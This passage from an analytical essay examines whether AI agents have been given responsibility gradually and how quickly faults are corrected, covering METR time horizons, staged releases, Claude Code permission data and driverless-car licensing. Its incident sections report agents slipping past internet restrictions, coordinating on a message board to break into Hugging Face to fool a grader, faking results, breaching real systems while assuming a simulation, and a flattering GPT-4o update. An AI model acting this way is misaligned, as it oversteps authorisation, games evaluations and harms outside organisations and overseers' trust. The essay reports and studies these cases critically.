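Developers could make the dispute much easier to resolve by publishing forecasts before each release and letting somebody else score them. Williams and colleagues came close to this when they fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real figures, but those predictions used a method they had changed after the model's release. In a stricter version, developers would publicly commit to the method, the kinds of misbehaviour and the expected rates before releasing the model.

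A fair score would also count kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed, because a developer could get the rate of every listed kind right and still miss the failure that mattered. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), Hannah Sheahan argues that some failures inevitably appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

An independent scorer would need private conversations, but OpenAI notes that laboratories usually can't share these with academics or safety organisations. Williams and colleagues tried a public collection of older chats. Forecasts based on it were typically wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9 per cent of the time. That is useful to an outsider with no other data, but it wouldn't be enough to check a developer's claim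 about a rare and serious fault.

Forecasts about ordinary chat would not show whether an AI behaves as well when more is at stake. To test that, a company could use its agent's record with payments of up to £1,000 to predict how it will handle payments of up to £10,000, then raise the limit for a small number of accounts and compare the results with the prediction. It could do the same at the next limit. If the forecasts stayed accurate as the sums grew, that would be evidence that good conduct carries over to higher stakes. If they became less accurate at each step, the company would have a reason to stop before the sums became ruinous.

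At each limit, the company could also vary what it told the agent about the task's purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If the agent handled the payments the same way whatever it believed about them, that would be much better evidence than a clean record alone. No such experiment can include a failure that nobody would survive, so people would have to extrapolate to that case from the steps they had been able to test.

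## Whether AI has been given responsibility by degrees

A company hands over responsibility gradually if it raises its AI agent's payment limit, checks the results, and only then raises the limit again. Whether people have generally done this with AI can partly be checked from the record, but the record differs for what models can do, who may use them, and what they may do unsupervised. Parents keep track of all three at once, whereas in AI a developer's researchers largely determine what a model can do, its managers decide who gets it, and users often decide how closely to supervise it.

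### How quickly models' abilities have grown

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how much models can do on their own. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

In the table below, the figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list that has included the model since May, and its range comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

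| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | About 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | About 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected partners | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

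METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, so the January figures are approximate.

A 16-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person 16 hours. It doesn't mean that the model can safely work alone for that long, because a model that succeeds usually takes much less time, and failing about half the time would be unacceptable in a job such as bookkeeping.

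METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. At the faster rate, the tasks a leading model could manage would roughly quadruple in length in the six months a teenager might hold a learner's permit. This fits both Barak's expectation that tasks would steadily get longer and his later worry about how close together the steps could come.

New models arrive even faster than that comparison suggests. Anthropic gave partners Mythos Preview in April 2026, then released Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 by the end of November. In many US states, a teenager who got a learner's permit in April would have qualified to drive alone only shortly before Mythos 5.2 appeared.

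Calendar time can understate how much a developer learns about a model. Millions of people may use it in its first two months, which is more experience than a family gathers in a childhood. But some mistakes take a while to show. If an agent misclassifies a kind of expense in April, an auditor may not discover it until the following spring, when the company may be using an agent three generations newer.

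The measure is also least reliable for the models people most want to know about. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation of the analysis tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Tenfold increases in the horizon also differ in difficulty. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

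Figures for ordinary work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The 50 per cent horizon on this work would so be about two or three hours, well short of 16. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates both what agents can do in real jobs and how fast they are improving. OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over, and may have chosen harder ones as the agents improved, so the two sets of tasks differ in more than realism. Still, success rates at least doubled in about seven months on real work too.

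Progress is uneven across kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, includes more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of the designs useful. People can generally rely on a child who can do calculus to add up a bill, but they can't assume that a model that does a hard task well will also do an easier one well.

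The steps may be getting bigger. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that, on well-defined tasks, the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR roughly estimated that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

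Models' abilities have grown gradually in that each model has been a fairly small advance on the last, although the advances come quickly. A small advance can still matter a great deal if it takes a model past a threshold. Willison (2026) described Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model similar to its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic thought the model was so good at finding security flaws that the company didn't release it to the public.

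### Who gets a new model first

In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a few users or limits its powers, then widens access. The best-known early example is GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs and would now seem weak. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the second in May, the third in August and the largest in November.

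During the nine months, outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and whether software could detect it, while OpenAI looked for misuse of the versions already published. It found no strong evidence of misuse, and readers judged the largest version's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's. Each stage thus produced evidence about the next. By August, however, two graduate students had published their own copy of the full model, so further delay could prevent little harm.

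OpenAI didn't always release models this way afterwards. For well over a year, developers had to join a waiting list to use GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, but in November 2022 OpenAI opened ChatGPT to anyone who signed up.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in stages more like those for GPT-2. On 7 April 2026, it gave the model only to about 50 organisations, through Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws in important software before others had a model that could exploit them. Anthropic listed Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

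Eight weeks later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would get access if they met the company's requirements. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic had consulted the security industry, the maintainers of open-source software and the US government. The flaws found were good evidence that the model was useful to defenders, but weaker evidence that it was safe to give to more people, since attackers could also use it to find flaws.

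The public got much of the same ability in June through Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Its successor, Fable 5.1, refuses risky requests or passes them to another Claude model, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Going from 50 organisations to a public version with safeguards took about two months.

Access also shrank at one point, when Mythos 5 became unavailable. Announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page include an apology to customers for this, followed by a notice that the US government had lifted export controls and approved the model's return to a set of US organisations. This is a rare case of someone outside the company deciding who could use a model, although export controls restrict who can have a technology and don't involve testing how the model behaves.

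OpenAI moved much faster with GPT-6 Astra. On 3 September 2026 it began giving the model to a limited set of organisations, and it planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. It reserved advanced help with cybersecurity for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses to give it. A few days are long enough to discover that a safeguard blocks harmless questions, but not to see how an agent handles a month's accounts, so most of what OpenAI knew about such work had to come from earlier testing and restricted internal use.

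Access to dangerous knowledge has therefore widened by degrees, at least for the most capable models of 2026. But parents who hold back a house key are judging whether the child is ready, whereas Anthropic vetted the organisations that wanted to use Mythos, because its main fear was that a person would misuse the model. An agent can still behave badly when an honest employee of a vetted bank uses it.

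The public stages also leave out a model's earliest users, the staff of the company that made it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford notes, in a comment that appears in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that AI companies have more powerful models in-house than the ones they sell. Staff use the newest models on some of the most sensitive work, including developing their successors. A cautious public launch may therefore come late in a model's use.

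### How much agents do without approval

Much of the data on what agents do on their own comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The study covered Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the setting. People who had used it fewer than 50 times set it to approve every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By a user's 750th session, the figure was over 40 per cent.

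Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping) compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic infers that they had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. This is plausible, and it would be a sensible way to supervise. But experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs, which would need more interruptions under either style of supervision.

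The median unsupervised stretch lasted 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Their length didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that the growth came partly from people's increasing confidence and more ambitious projects. Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

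The stakes were mostly low. Programming made up almost half of the actions in the wider sample, and only 0.8 per cent of the actions looked irreversible. That is still about 8,000, though some may have been part of simulations. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the actions. Claude made these judgements, and Anthropic found that it tended to report human involvement where there was none.

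Parents usually stop watching the easy things first, but people using Claude Code were less involved in the harder tasks. They were involved in 87 per cent of the actions on the simplest tasks and only 67 per cent on the most complex, because nobody wants to approve each of several thousand steps. Claude Code partly made up for the difference by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

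Users made most of these decisions, and they aren't in the position of a parent. A programmer who switches off the permission prompts gets the work done sooner, but if the agent deletes a customer's data, the customer may suffer much of the harm. The agent doesn't mature over the 750 sessions either, since its weights stay fixed. The user's trust does grow, but this can happen because the agent keeps doing well or because the user is tired of answering prompts.

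Anthropic later published evidence that tiredness plays a large part. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. For a better test, the company had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and insert one plainly dangerous command into each person's prompts. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

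Anthropic responded by handing the checking to a separate program, which in auto mode reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The program stopped 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in late October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

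On these figures, the change probably made Claude Code safer as well as freer. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose by approving a bad command, so people may be more careful at work. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, though users had chosen their own mode and may have differed in other ways. All of this is Anthropic's analysis of its own product, and the company has something to gain, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more changes to their code.

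A large group of users got the new default in the same month, whether they had run 750 sessions or none, and their agents stopped waiting for permission unless the users restored that rule. Whatever its merits, the change wasn't based on how each agent had performed. Similarly, parents who gave every child in the street a house key on the same day might have excellent reasons, such as a new alarm system, but they wouldn't be responding to what each child had done. The record therefore shows a fairly gradual increase in unsupervised work for individual users up to the summer of 2026, followed by an abrupt change in the default.

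At AI developers, people have less attention to give each agent, and those running the most agents cannot watch each one closely. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16, according to iXBT's Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents together did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from half a day.

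### How California licensed driverless cars

Driverless cars have been given responsibility more deliberately, in stages. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may put the cars on the road, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge fares. Waymo went through the stages over nine years.

| Stage | What it allows | When Waymo reached it |
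|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | The car drives itself while a trained person sits ready to take over | 2014 |
| Driverless testing | Nobody sits at the wheel, but the company can't yet sell a service | 2018 |
| Deployment | The public may use the cars, within set limits | 2021, at first with a safety driver |
| Paid driverless rides across San Francisco, day and night | An ordinary taxi service without a driver | August 2023 |

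The company also had to report its collisions and, during testing, its mileage and each time the system handed over control or a person took it back. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in California and elsewhere. Waymo calculated that they had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Companies must report such crashes to the federal government, so others can check much of Waymo's comparison.

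Even this record is too short to show much about deaths, the rarest harm. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have only about one and a half deaths in 127 million miles. A difference of one or two deaths could easily be chance.

Cruise, a Waymo rival owned mostly by General Motors, is an example of the stages working in reverse. In August 2023 it got permission for paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco, on the same day as Waymo. On 2 October a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but evidently neither the system nor its engineers had learned from the earlier miles that this kind of collision was an exception.

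Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them, since Cruise's first account had left out the dragging. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the DMV had in effect sent it back to the first stage. The stages didn't prevent the accident, but they let the DMV, rather than Cruise, decide to return the cars to a lower stage afterward.

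General-purpose AI lacks several things that made this possible. Driving is a limited task, and a permit can restrict it further. Cruise's first deployment permit covered only certain streets at night, at up to 30 miles an hour. An agent with access to a company's computers might reconcile accounts in the morning and negotiate with a supplier in the afternoon. A permit that listed everything it could do would be out of date when the next model was released.

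AI agents also have no good equivalent of the mile as a measure of experience. Miles differ, as the pedestrian's case shows, but a million of them in a city will include plenty of rain, cyclists and double-parked vans. A million actions by a bookkeeping agent could all be corrections to the same sort of spreadsheet. A company can't tell from sessions, actions or METR's hours how much experience an agent has had with jobs where a mistake could ruin the company.

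Above all, nobody licenses the agent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that rules on independent audits are taking shape slowly, and that access for evaluators such as METR depends on company policy. Anthropic has offered six METR staff access much like an employee's, which is more than most companies allow. But Anthropic could decide what METR published about its research, whereas the DMV could take Cruise's cars off the road for omitting information.

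This matters because developers are under strong pressure to shorten the stages. General Motors had told investors that Cruise might bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, but Cruise still had to wait for its permits. An AI developer that delays a launch loses customers to rivals that don't, and Anthropic has just sold shares to the public. Users and staff add to the pressure. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best programming agents for three months, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. People who value an agent that much are unlikely to insist on a longer trial period.

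## Whether mistakes can still be corrected after release

A short trial period matters less if people can correct mistakes afterwards. For example, a company that lets its bookkeeping agent work unsupervised too soon may lose far less if it stops the agent a day after spotting the first wrong payment than if an auditor discovers the problem months later.

To correct a fault after release, someone has to notice it and find the cause, the developer has to limit or retrain the model, and someone has to check that the repair worked. Failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how long these steps take.

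### Correcting a person and correcting a model

Suppose a 22-year-old in her first bookkeeping job pays an invoice from a fraudster. Her employer loses some money, an angry supplier tells her what happened, and she checks bank details carefully for the rest of her career. She can learn this without anyone knowing what went on in her brain. Her manager may review her payments for a month, which limits the damage and shows whether she has learned. But her experience doesn't teach a new bookkeeper at another company, who can still fall for the same trick.

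If an AI agent pays the fraudster, every copy of the model has the same weakness, and he can try the same email on every company that uses it. A customer's correction doesn't change the model's weights, so it lasts only as long as it remains in the agent's notes. The cause may also be harder to find, because a model's explanation of its mistake may have little to do with what produced it. The developer does have two large advantages over the manager. It can send a repair to every customer at once, and if no repair is ready, it can withdraw the version and bring back the old one, which an employer can't do with a bookkeeper.

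Having many copies of a model makes some steps in correcting its mistakes easier and others harder. Suppose the model makes a serious mistake in one job out of 10,000, customers recognise and report one in ten of these mistakes, and the developer acts after 20 reports.

Mistakes before the developer acts: 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200

The developer acts after 200 serious mistakes, however widely companies use the model. If its copies do a million jobs a day and make 100 serious mistakes a day, that takes two days. One bookkeeper with the same failure rate, doing 20 jobs a day, would take about 400 years to make 200 mistakes.

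From then on, the copies are a disadvantage, because together they make another 100 mistakes each day until the repair is finished. Faults that are hard to see are worse. If customers report only one mistake in a thousand, the developer acts only after 200 days, when the copies have made 20,000 mistakes.

### Five days of flattery

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an obviously faulty update to GPT-4o, a very widely used model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

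By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted about five days, three before the company recognised it and two more before the previous version was fully restored.

OpenAI could withdraw the update before it fully understood the cause, whereas parents who don't know why their son has started lying can't return him to an earlier state. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One gave the model extra reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

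OpenAI could also have stopped the update before release. Some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for flattery, and it released the update because users in a small trial liked the new version. The staged release failed because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and flattering answers score well on that measure. OpenAI later added tests for flattery and said it would let behaviour problems block a launch even when the figures looked good.

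### A model that kept trying

Only some of OpenAI's own staff were using its long-running model when it misbehaved, so the company had fewer people to protect. It suspended access, added safeguards and then restored limited use. On 20 July 2026, it published details of what the staff had encountered.

In one case, an OpenAI model was told to post its results only to an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its outside access, then posted there. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other participants had already seen the idea. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one produced by a rival company's model, Claude Opus 4.7.

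OpenAI could check its repair better than any parent could. It recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on the machine it was using. The command did no damage because it timed out, so the low severity rating may be partly due to luck.

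Replaying old failures tests a repair against known faults. OpenAI added that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. Its account doesn't date the first fault or the suspension, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the company acted.

On the day OpenAI published this account, its investigators discovered that other agents of theirs had broken into another company.

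### Practice that reached real systems

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The problem had begun in training two months earlier.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately and without the internet, but by 26 May one had got online. In late May an internal team saw examples of agents leaving messages and getting online, but the people who later led the security response didn't know that agents were using the service as a message board.

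A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff traced it to agents using the message board and decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought the shared service down. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed on 7 July.

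The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent had to break in through one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat instead, and by 8 July they had set up a new message board.

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

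Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on the 13th and made the attack public on the 16th. Agents then moved through OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July, when an alert finally led to an investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

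### What the agents took the situation to be

When Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning, they found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some wrote that it was unethical. One noted that the break-in went beyond what it had permission to do, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it, an excuse children also give. These findings differ from Fortune (2026), which had reported at the end of July that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task.

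More than 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in. A few refused. Only three to six considered telling a human, and none tried, apparently because they didn't regard it as their job or saw no easy way to do it.

The agents misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. They already knew how to produce the answers the test required, but believed a grader would also read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how to fool this grader. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

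Anthropic's models made a different mistake. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. A contractor's test environment was connected to the internet because someone had set it up incorrectly. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, all three models wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation.

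A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes the company's description of Claude Mythos 5's reasoning. The model recognised that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". It had enough information that it should have stopped, just as a learner driver who half suspects that the road is open to traffic should brake.

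Fixing the internet connection would not have been enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there too.

Mistakes made in practice do little harm only while something keeps the practice separate from the real world. In these tests, the developers had also removed some of the usual restraints to measure the most the models could do. A driving instructor might similarly remove his brake pedal because the lesson is in a closed car park, then discover that the car park opens onto a motorway. OpenAI later found that its models were more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test when it gave them the instructions and software setup of ordinary ChatGPT.

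Security tests are probably more dangerous than most practice, and an agent matching invoices in a mock accounts department is unlikely to attack anybody. But OpenAI's agents first got round their restrictions in training runs in May, weeks before the security test, and they did it to get on with their tasks. Once a model can find its own way out of a practice environment, the stakes depend on how well the developer has secured that environment as well as on what the model is practising.

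### How long it took

The longest delay in telling anyone affected may have been in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI agent gained access to a Medicare portal in June 2026. The access was discovered in August, and the government received a report on 10 September, 10 to 15 weeks after the access and 10 to 40 days after the discovery.

| Case | From the first fault to someone noticing | From noticing to stopping the model | When those affected found out |
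|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About 3 days | 1 to 2 days | Users saw the behaviour themselves |
| Long-running model | No dates published | No dates published | Mostly OpenAI's own staff |
| Hugging Face | About 2 weeks | 7 to 8 weeks | Hugging Face detected the attack itself |
| Anthropic's three breaches | About 3 months for the earliest | Same day | 4 days after the review began |
| Medicare portal | 1 to 3 months | Not known | 10 to 40 days after discovery |

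For the Hugging Face case, the table shows the time from the first note in May to the internal team's observations, and then to 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping the tests. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the attack.

Once somebody with authority understood the problem, stopping the model took hours or days. Anthropic suspended all its security tests on 23 July, the day it started looking, and had found all three breaches by the next day. Most of the time was spent noticing a fault or, at OpenAI, getting one team's observations to the people who could act on them. Families have the same problem when a teacher has known about something for a month before the parents find out at the end of term.

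### Looking for the cause

OpenAI believes its training contributed to the attack. In one run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools didn't work, and the graders sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that had to recreate a program broke into the original, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI also thinks agents it had trained to cooperate on shared tasks carried the habit over to tasks they should have done alone.

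This explanation is plausible and resembles the case of the bookkeeping agent that earns a high score by editing the checking script. But outsiders have checked little of it. The seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the planned repairs would work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they disclosed in the text any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

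The investigators had six days and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had also faked some of the recorded results, apparently to test a way of fooling the grader.

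The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation would have to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned measures would reliably address the cause. METR says this could take weeks or months. Developers now release new models every few months, so by the time anyone had found the cause in one model, its successor might already be in use.

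### The repairs

In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks. It now requires software to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training and tests that involve tools. After one of the most severe alerts, the people on call should stop the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

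The company is also changing its rewards so that agents score well for recognising an impossible task and stopping. This addresses the suspected cause, while stronger containment, such as cutting off internet access during training, only limits the damage.

Anthropic took similar steps. Nolan (2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic has also added tests of the behaviours involved, including a badly configured security exercise that no model can solve within the rules.

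Checking whether all this worked is the weakest step. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and calls the problem "unsettled science". A repair may also not last. In a separate Anthropic experiment, Claude devised methods for correcting narrow alignment faults, with encouraging results. But Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

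OpenAI's next models provide a partial check on whether mistakes can be corrected after release. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model overstepped its authorisation. This is evidence that tests before release could now stop a launch, but also that the fault remained. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did well in Gray Swan's tests of cheating, but it also shows more signs of recognising tests, which may explain part of the apparent improvement. A few months of real use should provide more evidence, if someone counts the failures.

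### Whether the loop worked

Barak could reasonably cite the summer of 2026 in support of the gradual view. The failures were serious, but people survived them, investigated them and changed how they worked. OpenAI gave up training time and later a product launch. Within two days, its disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents, so the lesson reached a rival's models as well, which rarely happens between families when a teenager crashes a car.

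Others attribute the same sequence of events to good luck. OpenAI had warnings in May, June and early July and continued testing. Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the attack and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Rep. Casar's office makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, whose earliest breach went undetected for roughly three months. The office sees nothing in Anthropic's account to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught the breaches.

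Chance may also have helped to end the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents on the message board, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control killed them, and found no sign that the agents had run out of their budgets. Activity had already fallen a lot by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest.

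OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so they would be expected to do well on this case.

The second reading explains the delays better. The loop produced large changes, but only after a break-in at an outside company. Earlier, less harmful warnings led to very little change. This supports Barak's expectation that smaller failures will come before larger ones more than it supports the hope that people will respond to the smaller ones. The agents' aims also limited the damage. They took credentials and private code, but they were trying to improve their score on a test and mostly looked for information about how it was graded. The company could have been just as slow to notice agents with more harmful aims.

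The next incident will be a better test than arguing about the last one. If OpenAI stops a similar attack within its 30 minutes, the correction loop will have improved a great deal. If the victim is again the first to report the attack, the summer's lessons will have had less effect than the announcements suggested.

### Models that keep learning

The developer had to make all these repairs because the models couldn't learn lastingly from their own mistakes at work. Research on *continual learning* aims to change this by letting a model keep adjusting its weights, or some other lasting memory, while people use it. If a bookkeeper told such an agent on Monday that it had paid the wrong supplier, the agent would still retain the correction on Friday without consulting its notes. In this respect, it would be much more like the 22-year-old.

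One technical obstacle to correcting a released model is that training a network on new material can damage what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An agent trained on a company's new expense codes might get worse at spotting suspicious invoices. Developers can reduce this by mixing old examples into the new training or by protecting the weights that matter most to earlier skills, but protecting too many weights limits what the network can learn.

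Letting AI agents learn after release would help them change in response to a mistake, but would make some other steps in correcting it harder. If each company's copy learns separately, 10,000 companies will soon have 10,000 slightly different agents. A bad habit that one agent picks up stays in one office, as it would with a person. But the developer's tests no longer describe any of the agents exactly, and a fix applied to all of them may work on only some. If the copies pool what they learn, every customer benefits from a correction made anywhere, but is also harmed if someone teaches one copy badly, through carelessness or on purpose.

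The GPT-4o update is a small example of how learning from users can go wrong. Users' approval shaped a single dated release, and there was an earlier version to go back to. In a model that learned from approval all the time, flattery could grow a little each week, with no clear date when the problem began. A developer could save a snapshot every night and compare it with earlier ones, which would help people notice the change. But going back three months would also erase everything useful the model had learned since then.

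Agents on the message board took up goals from one another, and one dropped its doubts about running unauthorised code after another posted permission to go ahead. These influences came through the text each agent read and did not change its weights during the test. A further danger is that, in a model that kept learning, some of them might last into the next job. Nobody has shown this happening on such a scale, but the possibility is a reason to decide who may teach a model before letting it learn at work.

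### Harm that no repair undoes

Withdrawing a version of a model changes what the model does next but doesn't undo the effects of what it has already done. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the GPT-4o update as endorsing harmful ideas. Restoring the old version would not have helped anyone who had already ended a relationship or stopped taking medicine with the model's encouragement. Similarly, the lenient courts Zimring describes did nothing for the victims of young offenders.

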